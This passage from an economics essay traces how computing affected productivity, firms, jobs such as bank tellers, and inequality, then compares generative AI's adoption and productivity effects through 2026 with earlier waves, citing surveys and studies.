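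Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues reopened the argument in 2014 with a study of American manufacturing. Once they left out the industries that made computers, they found little evidence that heavy users of information technology had raised productivity faster than other manufacturers after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did rise faster, output had usually fallen relative to other industries, and employment had fallen even more. If an industry's output drops by 10 per cent and its workforce by 20 per cent, output per worker rises by 12.5 per cent even though the industry is producing less. The finding seriously weakens the case that computers caused a general revival in manufacturing. It is less relevant to shops, wholesalers and finance, which owned most of the computers.

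The end of the surge is harder to explain than its beginning. Productivity growth slowed in the United States before the financial crisis of 2008. In his slides titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) counts slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. One possible explanation is that reorganising around networked computers was a one-off improvement. A retailer becomes more productive while it learns to track its stock by computer, but after that it has to find something else to improve.

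### How long were the lags?

National productivity figures moved long after the technology first went on sale.

| Technology | First available | Productivity growth speeds up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in factories | Early 1880s | 1919 | Almost 40 years |
| Business computers | Early 1950s | 1995 | Just over 40 years |
| Ready-made personal computers | 1977 | 1995 | 18 years |

The last two rows have the same end date, and the productivity surge may be partly due to both, as well as to the networks that connected them.

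Individual firms saw results much sooner. In *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied about 600 large American firms between 1987 and 1994, during the years of the paradox. Firms that added computers produced more within a year. In the version published in 2003, the gains over five to seven years were up to five times as large as those over one year, as we would expect if firms needed time to reorganise. That fits Bresnahan's estimate that early users of organisation-wide systems needed about five years. He thought later users would need perhaps another five to copy them.

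A decade of co-invention therefore cannot alone explain the whole forty years. Until the late 1980s, the gains were missing mainly because firms owned too few computers to affect national productivity figures, however they used them. After that, computers were common enough to matter, and the cost of reorganising better explains why the gains took several more years to appear.

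## Who gained from the earlier waves, and who lost?

The productivity gains from computers went partly to customers as lower prices, partly to owners as profit and partly to employees as pay. The companies that sold the computers are the easiest group to follow because so many of them failed.

### From IBM to Microsoft to the phone makers

IBM had roughly 70 per cent of the mainframe market in the 1960s, and people in the industry called its American competitors the Seven Dwarfs. IBM lost a total of about $13 billion in 1992 and 1993. By then the profits in computing had moved to Microsoft, whose operating systems ran on nearly all personal computers, and to Intel, which made most of their processors.

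| Wave | Firms that came to lead | Their earlier business | Strong firms that fell behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business records | IBM | Punched-card machines | Remington Rand, which sold the Univac |
| Personal computing | Microsoft, Intel | Software for hobbyists; memory chips | Digital Equipment, Wang, eventually IBM |
| Internet | Google, Amazon, Facebook | None (all three were new) | Microsoft, in web search |
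| Smartphones | Apple, Google | Personal computers and music players; web search | Nokia, BlackBerry, Microsoft, Intel |

New classes of computer usually found new buyers first and took the old leaders' customers later. *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* explains why the leaders did not respond sooner, using an idea from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School. At first the new machines are too weak for the leaders' own customers, so the leaders have little reason to build them.

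By the time cheaper machines are good enough, the leader's business depends on higher prices. Suppose a company sells a minicomputer for $100,000 that costs $50,000 to build. The remaining $50,000 pays for sales visits, installation and support. A $3,000 personal computer with the same margin leaves $1,500, which might not cover the visits. Digital Equipment was second only to IBM in the late 1980s, but it never did well in personal computers, and the PC maker Compaq bought it in 1998.

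Companies that entered a market early did not always keep their lead. IBM was early in personal computers, but it lost ground to the many firms that copied its PC, and in 2005 it sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo. Microsoft sold software for pocket computers and phones years before the iPhone. It charged phone makers for a licence, while Google gave Android away and earned its money from advertising. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion the following year.

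Christensen's theory also did poorly in an outside test. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of his own examples from many industries, and only seven matched all the main parts of the theory. Competition law may also have mattered. The US government pursued antitrust cases against IBM from 1969 to 1982 and against Microsoft from 1998, which gave both companies reason to be careful with smaller rivals.

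Most of the companies that failed had never led a market. According to Bell, up to hundreds of firms compete when a class of computer forms, and between two and a dozen main ones remain when it matures. Between the mid-1980s and 2000, more than 40 companies started up and closed trying to build large computers out of many microprocessors. An investor who correctly foresaw the next class of computer could still easily have picked a company that went bankrupt.

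### How much did innovators keep?

Even the successful companies kept only a small share of the value their products created. In a 2004 study, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value of innovation in the United States between 1948 and 2001.

A firm that finds a way to make a $10 product for $9 can go on charging $10 and keep the whole dollar if nobody can copy its method. As competitors catch up, the price falls towards $9 and customers get the saving. Nordhaus therefore compared productivity growth, which shows how far costs fell, with changes in prices and profits. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 per cent of the saving at first and that this extra profit then shrank by about 20 per cent a year.

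At those rates, an invention that saves $100 a year earns its owner $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After 15 years, the owner has received about $34 of the $1,500 saved, or 2.3 per cent.

The estimate depends on a judgement about how much profit firms would have made without innovating. It also counts all productivity growth as innovation, including gains from better roads or schools, which no inventor could have charged for. That makes the inventors' share look smaller than it was. The estimate is also an average for the whole economy, so a company like Microsoft could have had a much larger share.

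Nordhaus's data end before Google and Facebook became large. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that in 1980 the average American firm charged 21 per cent more than it cost to make one extra unit, and that in 2016 it charged 61 per cent more. This suggests firms were keeping more of the gains, though economists still argue about how much of the increase is profit. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so a software company needs a large markup just to pay its programmers.

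Free online services allow a rough check on how the gains were split between users and companies. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answer in 2017 was $17,530 for all search engines and $322 for social media. That year Google's parent company took in about $210 for each American adult, or 1.2 per cent of the median value for search. Facebook took in about $84 for each user in the United States and Canada, or 26 per cent of the median value for social media.

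These are revenues, not profits, and they come from advertisers. The search figure also overstates what Google contributed, because people who lost Google would use another search engine. Still, the two percentages are so far apart that a single figure is unlikely to describe all large platforms. Nordhaus's 2 per cent may be about right for search but looks much too low for social media.

### Which tasks could a computer take over?

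Economists noticed in the 1980s and 1990s that workplaces with more computers also employed more graduates. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, tried to explain why by looking at tasks instead of whole jobs. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Many everyday tasks aren't routine in this sense because the people who do them can't state the rules they follow, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described as knowing more than we can tell.

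Routine work can require skill. Bookkeeping takes training, but its rules fit in a manual, whereas nobody in 2003 could program a machine to tidy a cluttered room as a cleaner does. The account therefore predicts that computers replace clerks and assembly workers, make professionals and managers more valuable, and have little direct effect on cleaners.

To test this, Autor and colleagues used a government handbook in which examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. They chose five of these scales to represent types of task and ranked each job against the jobs of 1960, so the 1960 average was 50 on each scale.

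| Type of task | Example | Predicted effect of computers | Change in average rank, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine information work | Bookkeeping | Replace people | −8.7 |
| Routine manual work | Repetitive assembly | Replace people | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine analysis | Legal research | Raise demand | +6.8 |
| Nonroutine interaction | Managing staff | Raise demand | +11.5 |
| Nonroutine manual work | Cleaning | Little direct effect | Fell, but more slowly than in the 1960s |

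In the 1960s both kinds of routine work were still increasing. The later shifts were largest in industries that adopted computers quickly, and they occurred among workers at every level of education. Industries that relied heavily on routine work in 1960 tended to use more computers by 1997, as the account predicts. But that relationship explains only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries, so many other factors affected which industries bought computers.

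Their mathematical model shows how this could affect wages:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1 − β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

The plus sign means that a computer can stand in for a routine worker, and the multiplication means that production needs both routine and nonroutine work. The exponent β is nonroutine work's share of income. If β is one half and the price of computers halves, the routine wage also halves, because employers won't pay a worker more than a computer costs for the same work. Employers then use four times as much routine work for each nonroutine worker, nearly all of it done by computers, and the nonroutine wage doubles.

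Taken literally, the model implies that clerks' wages should have fallen as fast as computer prices, but they did not. Computers were never perfect substitutes for clerks, and many clerks moved to other work. Autor and colleagues say the argument needs only a weaker assumption, that computers replace routine work more easily than nonroutine work. That assumption supports the direction of the prediction but not its size.

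Autor reported in 2015 that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs had fallen from 60 per cent of American employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. Employment grew in both well-paid professional jobs and low-paid services such as cleaning and personal care, a pattern economists call polarisation.

The distinction between routine and nonroutine work explains wages and the demand for graduates less well. Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand found that growth in demand for highly skilled work slowed around 2000, although computers kept getting cheaper. The boundary between the two kinds of work also moved. Autor and colleagues classed driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as nonroutine, but machines later learned to do both from examples rather than from written rules.

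### Bank tellers and the cash machine

After computers such as ERMA had automated much of the bookkeeping at banks, cash machines took over two of a teller's most routine tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. Banks installed the first machines in the 1970s, and the number in the United States quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016).

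Bessen gives two reasons in *Toil and Technology* (2015). Cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches to win customers. Tellers also spent more of their time on work the machines could not do, such as getting to know small-business owners and selling them loans.

By his figures, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Banks would have needed 54 per cent more urban branches to keep the same number of tellers, but they opened 43 per cent more. Urban teller jobs therefore fell by about 7 per cent, a small loss given that the technology removed a third of the staff from each branch. Nationally, tellers would have had to number about 720,000 in 2010 to keep their 1980 share of American jobs.

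In Bessen's other example, power looms eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, so sales had to grow more than fiftyfold before weaving jobs could increase. Sales did grow that much, because cloth became much cheaper and people had owned very little of it, whereas banks would never have opened fifty times as many branches.

Some writers doubt that cash machines led to many of the new branches. Chace, in *The ATM automation meme*, credits a 1994 law that removed many restrictions on opening branches across state lines. California provides some support for this. The San Francisco Fed (1999), a regional arm of the US central bank, reported that the number of branches rose by 15 per cent nationally between 1991 and 1997 but fell by 15 per cent in California. Californian banks had the same machines as banks elsewhere, and the state had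 let them open branches anywhere within its borders for decades. If making branches cheaper were enough to increase their number, California should have gained some. However, the state also had several large bank mergers in those years, which may explain part of the fall.

Most of the growth in teller numbers may also have come before cash machines became common. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, gives a different count, of just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. If this is roughly comparable with the MIT count, the number of tellers grew by about 200,000 in the 1970s, when cash machines were still rare, and by half that or less over the next thirty years. The Cleveland Fed's *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997) described a considerable drop in total bank employment over the previous decade.

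Managers' choices also affected who gained and who lost. *It's Not Just the ATMs*, a study of two American banks, found that new technology and restructuring raised the earnings of employees with degrees. The effects on tellers differed because the banks chose different strategies for their lower-skilled jobs.

After 2010 teller numbers fell quickly. The country had more than 90,000 branches at the peak and about 20,000 fewer by 2023, according to *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, which attributes the decline to mobile banking. The pattern of closures fits that explanation. Banks were most likely to close branches where customers moved their money in search of better interest rates, and those customers tended to be younger, better educated and happy to bank by phone. In recent years banks closed about 5 per cent of these branches a year,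 compared with less than 2 per cent of branches where customers rarely moved their money.

There were 339,200 tellers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*. That is 38 per cent fewer than the MIT figure for 2010. Roughly half of the fall came from branch closures, and the rest from fewer tellers in each branch. The bureau expects another 13 per cent decline by 2035.

Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, and tellers could still be useful in them. Banking apps reduced the need for tellers by giving customers one less reason to visit a branch, since they could deposit a cheque from a photograph. A forecast based only on the tasks machines could do would have predicted the decline in tellers about thirty years too early, while extrapolating from the figures for 1980–2010 would have missed it.

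### How much of the rise in inequality did computers cause?

The pay gap between American graduates and other workers widened after 1980 even though the number of graduates was growing, so employers' demand for graduates must have grown faster than the supply. Autor and colleagues calculate that changes in tasks explain 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998. An earlier version of the study, from 2001, put the share at 30 to 40 per cent, according to their summary. Both figures cover only demand for graduates, not other parts of inequality such as the very high incomes of executives and investors.

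David Card and John DiNardo objected in 2002 that the timing of the rise in wage inequality didn't match the spread of computers. Inequality rose fastest in the early 1980s, when few people used computers at work, and levelled off in the 1990s, when computers were widespread. Changes in the minimum wage fit the timing better at the bottom of the pay scale. The federal minimum stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose by almost half, so it lost about a third of its value.

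Direct evidence that computers raised their users' pay turned out to be weak. Alan Krueger found in 1993 that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 per cent more than similar workers who didn't. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke then found a pay advantage of about the same size in Germany for people who used a pencil at work. Presumably this was because well-paid people tended to work at desks, not because pencils raised their pay.

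Bresnahan and Yin (2017), in *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies in the Workplace Today*, argue that computers raised inequality mainly by increasing demand for managers and professionals. They think firms saved little by replacing clerks, who were few and fairly low-paid. An automatic billing system was more valuable for the database it created, which managers could use to see which customers paid late or to design a better service. Working out such changes takes managers and professionals, so their pay rose. Bresnahan and Yin also point out that software has taken over most of the detailed work of programming, but demand for programmers has still grown.

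This account and the routine-task account both predict more demand for graduates and less for clerks. Firms that replaced clerks also usually reorganised at the same time, so the two accounts are hard to tell apart in national data. They suggest different remedies, though. Retraining a billing clerk to use a new program helps if the problem is one obsolete task, but it does not give the clerk the experience needed to redesign a department.

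Bessen says inequality also grew within occupations. Graphic designers had to move from print to websites and then to phones, and schools could not keep up. The best designers taught themselves and could earn more than $100,000 a year, while the median designer's pay barely changed in thirty years.

Other researchers attribute large shares of the growth in inequality to other causes. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld attributed a fifth to a third of the growth in American wage inequality to the decline of unions. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to automation, but they counted industrial robots and other machinery as well as software. These shares can't be added together because they overlap and measure different things. The evidence that computers reduced routine work is much stronger than the evidence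 that they caused any particular share of inequality.

### Why did poor countries fall behind if they got the technology?

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied how 25 major technologies of the past two centuries spread through 139 countries. They separated two measures that averages tend to combine: the adoption lag, which is how long a technology takes to reach a country after its invention, and the intensity of use, which is how much the country then uses it relative to its income. For example, a country that got the telephone forty years late but eventually had as many lines per dollar of income as the United States had a long lag and normal intensity.

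The average lag was 42 years, but lags shrank over time, especially in poor countries. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other. However, the gap in how intensively countries used technologies widened. Across all the technologies, non-Western countries used them about half as intensively as Western ones (a group that includes Japan), and the difference is larger for recent inventions. By 2024, for example, 93 per cent of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 27 per cent in low-income countries, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

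In 1820 the average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri estimated how late technologies arrived in different countries and how intensively they were used there, then put these estimates into a model of economic growth. In the model, these differences alone produced 75 per cent of the increase in the income gap. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and low intensity of use in the twentieth.

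Low use of a technology may be a result of poverty as much as a cause of it. Comin and Mestieri allow for this by assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income, and they report similar results under other assumptions. But their measure of intensity still reflects anything else that discourages use, including bad roads, high taxes, scarce credit and politicians who protect an older industry. Their study shows where the gap in use opened up, but they say they do not try to explain why. A government that wanted to close the gap would still have to find out which of those obstacles mattered.

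Gaps also opened within rich countries. Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein found that between 1995 and 2000 advanced business use of the internet was associated with substantial wage growth in only 6 per cent of American counties. Those counties were already richer, more populous and better educated, and had more industries that relied on computing. Businesses in remote places had fewer of the skilled workers needed to make use of the internet, so it did not help those places catch up as many people had expected.

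### Did it matter where the computer was invented?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that, among rich countries, the advantage from a general-purpose technology goes to the one that spreads it most widely through its economy. Many historians believe instead that a country becomes dominant by being first to bring a disruptive technology into key industries, as Britain did with textiles and iron, according to a review by the IMF (2024). Ding thinks this view puts too much weight on a few industries.

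Japan is Ding's main example from the computer age. In the late 1980s, Japanese companies had about half of world semiconductor sales and led in consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding argues that Japan never did so because America had far more software engineers and computer scientists, so ordinary businesses could put computers to use. This fits the importance of co-invention in the move away from mainframes.

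The Japanese case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States also did much of the inventing. American companies developed the microprocessor, the spreadsheet and most of the important software, so comparing the two countries cannot separate the effect of inventing the technology from the effect of using it widely. Japan also had a property and stock-market crash around 1990, followed by a banking crisis and a shrinking workforce, which would have slowed its growth however many software engineers it had. Ding's other cases come from two earlier industrial revolutions. With only three revolutions and a handful of countries to compare, an explanation can easily fit the cases, and it is hard to rule out others.

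### What recurred from wave to wave?

Computing got cheaper in every wave, and customers received most of the benefit, at least where several firms could supply the same thing. New companies took much of the new business, although IBM and Apple show that an established firm could lead again. The people and places that gained most usually already had what they needed to make use of computers, such as a degree, a team of programmers or a reliable electricity supply. Cheaper machines did little for those who lacked these things, except when someone designed a use that didn't require what was missing, as M-Pesa's designers did in Kenya.

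The effects on jobs were much less regular. Routine office work expanded during the first years of business computing and contracted after 1970. Bank teller jobs survived the arrival of cash machines but declined when customers began banking by phone. Inequality did not consistently rise with computer spending either. In the late 1990s American firms were buying computers faster than ever, yet the wages of the lowest-paid workers rose after inflation for the first time in many years. Congress had raised the minimum wage, and unemployment had fallen to about 4 per cent, so employers had to compete for cleaners and shop assistants as well as for programmers.

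## Is AI being adopted and paying off faster than earlier computing?

In the spring of 2026, 45 per cent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images, sound or video on request. Workers used it during about 6 per cent of all working hours and estimated that it saved about 2 per cent. These figures are consistent because many people use AI only a little. They don't show how much AI has added to the country's output, which is harder to measure.

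The table gives results from the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 Americans online every quarter. The share of workers using AI comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a data series published by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists who run the survey's AI questions. The hours and the time saved come from *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

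| Americans aged 18–64 | Second half of 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI at work or elsewhere | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28% | 39% |
| Working hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours it saved, by users' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

### Has AI spread faster than the PC and the internet?

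In October 1984 the US government's monthly labour survey began asking workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) asked almost the same question about generative AI so that they could compare the answers. They surveyed more than 10,000 people in August and November 2024. The questionnaire first defined generative AI and gave some examples, and the quarter of respondents who had never heard of it skipped the rest.

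The respondents belonged to a commercial online panel, and people who answer surveys online may be keener on new technology than other people. A Pew Research Center survey provides a check, because it drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, Pew found that 27 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used ChatGPT. The online survey found 29 per cent six to nine months later, so its figure does not seem much too high.

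*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put total use of generative AI at just under 40 per cent in its draft and 45 per cent in its published version. Both figures are well above those for earlier technologies. About 20 per cent of Americans used the internet two years after its launch, and about 20 per cent used a computer three years after the launch of the PC.

These comparisons depend on what counts as a launch. Bick and his co-authors counted from the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022, dates they chose partly by asking ChatGPT. They could just as reasonably have counted from ready-made personal computers in 1977, the Mosaic browser in 1993 and paid access to GPT-3 in 2020.

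| Technology | Share of Americans using it | Years from the study's launch date | Years from the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 20% | 3 | 7 |
| Personal computer | 70% | 22 | 26 |
| Internet | 60% | 7 | 9 |
| Generative AI | 62% | 3½ | Almost 6 |

AI comes out ahead whichever dates one picks, but its lead over the internet can be as short as a year.

A bigger problem is that AI reached people who already owned everything they needed to use it. By 2022, about 97 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access. In Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming suggests that AI spread so quickly partly because computers and the internet served as "base layers". In the threshold formula, the price and the cost of complements were both close to zero for someone trying ChatGPT at home, so the result only had to be worth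 slightly more than nothing. That person may just have been curious, whereas a family that bought an IBM PC in 1981 must have expected a lot from it.

The split between home and work supports this explanation. In the draft's figures, 34 per cent of people used AI outside work after two years, compared with 5 per cent who used a computer at home in 1984. At work, where employers paid for the computers, 27 per cent used AI and 25 per cent used a computer. The revised data put AI further ahead at work, but its lead is still much larger when private use is included. The speed of adoption is therefore good evidence that AI was easy to get, but much weaker evidence that it is more useful than the PC was.

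Other surveys broadly agree that use is rising. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, reports that Gallup's survey and the Real-Time Population Survey show work use rising towards 50 per cent, while a series by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues shows it falling. It also reports that nearly 90 per cent of users use AI every week, but only about a quarter use it every day.

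### Which work does AI help with?

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues ran four surveys of workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that person's occupation, then asked which ones the person did and which of those AI regularly helped with.

Workers were most likely to use AI to read documents for technical information and to prepare research reports. About 61 per cent of the people who did each task used AI for it. Nobody in the study used AI to drive a truck or collect samples from patients. The study describes AI use as "widespread but shallow", since more than 80 per cent of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but AI use did not reach 70 per cent for any single task.

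Several earlier studies tried to predict which jobs AI would affect. One, by Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, estimated the share of each job's tasks in which a language model could at least double productivity. Its scores explain about half of the differences in AI use between occupations, but they were badly wrong about some jobs. The table shows some of the largest errors, using the scores that assume the most capable AI.

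| Occupation | Share using AI at work | Share predicted from the job's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 85% | 57% |
| Chief executives | 80% | 52% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
| Data entry keyers | 27% | 56% |
| Bank tellers | 18% | 52% |
| Receptionists | 8% | 54% |

Some of these percentages are based on small groups, since the study included any occupation with at least 20 respondents. It also found that 61 per cent of construction equipment operators used AI, which is hard to believe. But the overall pattern makes sense. A chief executive can paste a report into a chatbot whenever she likes, while a teller follows fixed procedures, handles customers' private data and probably needs permission to use AI.

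So far AI has mostly helped people who can choose their own tools. In 2024, 29 per cent of working men used AI, compared with 22 per cent of women. In 1984, working women were more likely than men to use a computer (30 per cent compared with 24 per cent), largely because employers had bought personal computers for their secretaries.

The survey doesn't count AI that does a job without the employee. If a chatbot answers customers' questions before they reach a representative, the remaining representatives can truthfully say that they don't use AI. AI could therefore be affecting clerks' jobs even though their reported use is low.

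People who do the same work also differ a great deal in how they use AI. The task explains only 11 per cent of the variation in whether someone uses AI for it, while the task and the individual together explain 44 per cent. Age, sex, race and education account for very little of the difference. Bick and colleagues think experience matters, because a person who has learned to use AI for one task finds it easier to try it on another. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Part of that gap may not come from learning, since enthusiasts would probably have both started earlier and found more uses. But a further test also suggested that learning carries over. Workers were more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks were ones where AI use was common among people in general. If learning does carry over, workers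 will keep finding more uses for AI for a while even without better models.

### How much time does it save?

New users seem to explain more of the growth in AI-assisted hours than heavier use by existing users does. The share of workers who used AI in the past week rose by 39 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while assisted hours rose by 54 per cent. Bick and colleagues found that the average time spent on AI by people who use it for work had stayed flat since late 2024. The FRED Blog, however, interprets the growth in hours as a sign that existing users rely on AI more heavily.

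People used AI in 6.3 per cent of working hours, and it saved 2.2 per cent of working hours. Work that takes an hour with AI would therefore have taken about an hour and 21 minutes without it, which is a useful gain over a small part of the week.

Bick and colleagues converted saved time into output using a standard economic model in which output depends on equipment as well as labour. In that model, saving 1.4 per cent of hours could raise productivity by 1.1 per cent. By the same ratio, saving 2.2 per cent of hours could raise it by about 1.7 per cent, or half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT appeared.

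This would be a very quick return by the standards of earlier computing. Even with software and staff included, Oliner and Sichel's estimate for computers in 1970–1992 was about a third of a percentage point a year. But their figures came from what firms had spent and earned, whereas the AI figure depends on workers being able to judge how long a job would have taken without AI, and on their spending the saved time working, which some presumably don't.

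### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of the share of firms that used AI in 2025 range from 7 to 88 per cent. Most of the spread comes from how the question was asked. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares official surveys in the United States and Europe, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives the American figure for the end of 2025. The highest figure in the table comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms carried out with the help of central banks.

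| Who answered | When | What counted as using AI | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms of all sizes | Early 2025 | Producing goods or services with it in the past two weeks | 7% |
| US firms of all sizes | End of 2025 | Any business use in the past two weeks | 18% |
| EU firms with at least ten employees | Early 2025 | Any of eight listed technologies | 20% |
| Senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025 – January 2026 | Any of a similar list | 69% |

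The American question of early 2025 covered only the use of AI in production, so a bakery that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements would have answered no. In Europe, five times as many firms used AI for some purpose as used it for production.

Surveys can give different results even when their wording is similar. In Germany, 65 per cent of firms reported using AI in the executive survey, compared with 26 per cent in the official survey, although the questions were similar. Bick and colleagues note that large firms seem to be over-represented in the executive survey, at least in the United States, where about 30 per cent of the firms in the sample had 100 or more employees, compared with 2 per cent of all firms. The executives were also asked about their own use of AI just before they were asked about their firm's, which may have made some of them more likely to say yes.

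Payment records don't depend on how survey questions are worded. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, which handles other firms' spending, and its customers may not be typical of all businesses.

Many employees also began using AI before their employers had decided anything about it. Deming told the Harvard Gazette that people were using it informally to write emails or look things up, while few companies had made it part of their operations. Personal computers had entered many offices in the same way.

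Whichever figure is right, few firms use AI heavily. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Over the previous three years, 89 per cent had seen no effect on sales per employee and more than 90 per cent no effect on employment. These answers can be consistent with the workers' reports of saved time. A firm's sales per employee rise and fall by several per cent for many reasons, so an executive could easily miss a gain of 2 per cent.

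The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years and to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 per cent, or 0.75 points a year, which is more than half the acceleration in American labour productivity after 1995. Employees, by contrast, thought AI would increase employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent. Executives also expected adoption to slow. In a later round of the survey, between May and July 2026, the share of firms expecting to start using some form of AI within three years was only 4 percentage points higher than the share expecting to stop, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

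### Can we see AI in the productivity figures?

Staff at the Federal Reserve Board think AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, published in November with most of the analysis finished in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Productivity growth had risen in recent years, but most of the increase seemed to have begun before generative AI spread. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

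National figures do not settle whether AI is raising productivity. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that output per hour grew by 2.16 per cent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.43 per cent in 2015–2019. But total factor productivity, which leaves out the effect of extra equipment, grew by 1.11 per cent a year after ChatGPT's launch, slightly below its historical average of 1.23 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). The two comparisons use different base periods, but both would fit if workers were producing more mainly because they had more equipment. The economist Alex Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains were not yet visible in national data, but in March 2026 he decided that a large upward revision to the figures showed the first signs of them.

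If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first in industries that use it heavily. Labour productivity in the American information sector rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 per cent in the whole economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres.

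But the information sector usually grows quickly. It has averaged 7.68 per cent a year since 2010, compared with 1.22 per cent for the economy. In the latest year both grew at about 1.8 times their average rate, so the information sector sped up by more percentage points but by about the same proportion as the economy.

By a rough calculation, the sector could account for almost half of the amount by which national productivity growth exceeded its average. It has only 1.8 per cent of the country's workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector produces roughly 7 per cent of output. Six extra percentage points of growth in 7 per cent of the economy add about 0.4 points to national growth. Some of the extra growth may come from new data centres, which produce a great deal with few employees. As with computer makers in the late 1990s, the gains may not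 extend far beyond the companies that supply the technology.

Bick and colleagues found that across 29 European countries, industries where 10 percentage points more firms used AI had 2 to 5 points more productivity growth over the periods ending in 2024. The same industries had shown no clear advantage in 2015–2019, before AI could have caused one. In U.S. industries where AI use by workers was 10 points higher, productivity grew 2.9 points more between 2022 and 2025, relative to each industry's earlier trend.

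These results can't be entirely the effect of AI. About 40 per cent of American workers use it, so a gain of 2.9 points in productivity for every 10 points of adoption would make the whole economy almost 12 per cent more productive, about twice the growth in labour productivity from all causes over roughly the same years. Industries that adopted AI quickly must also have been improving for other reasons, and Bick and his co-authors say they have not shown cause and effect.

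Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sorted American industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew fastest in the most exposed group, but the differences between the three groups' trends had changed little over time. If AI had started to raise productivity substantially, the most exposed group's lead should have been widening.

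Experiments find that AI speeds up particular tasks such as programming and customer support. Soto and colleagues explain why firms may gain less than their employees do. If a programmer writes code 10 per cent faster but the code then waits a week for approval, customers get the new software hardly any sooner. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives thought they had made. Firms could also be in the early part of the productivity J-curve. The data so far fit that explanation, but they also fit a technology whose benefits stay small.

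### The gap between the United States and Europe

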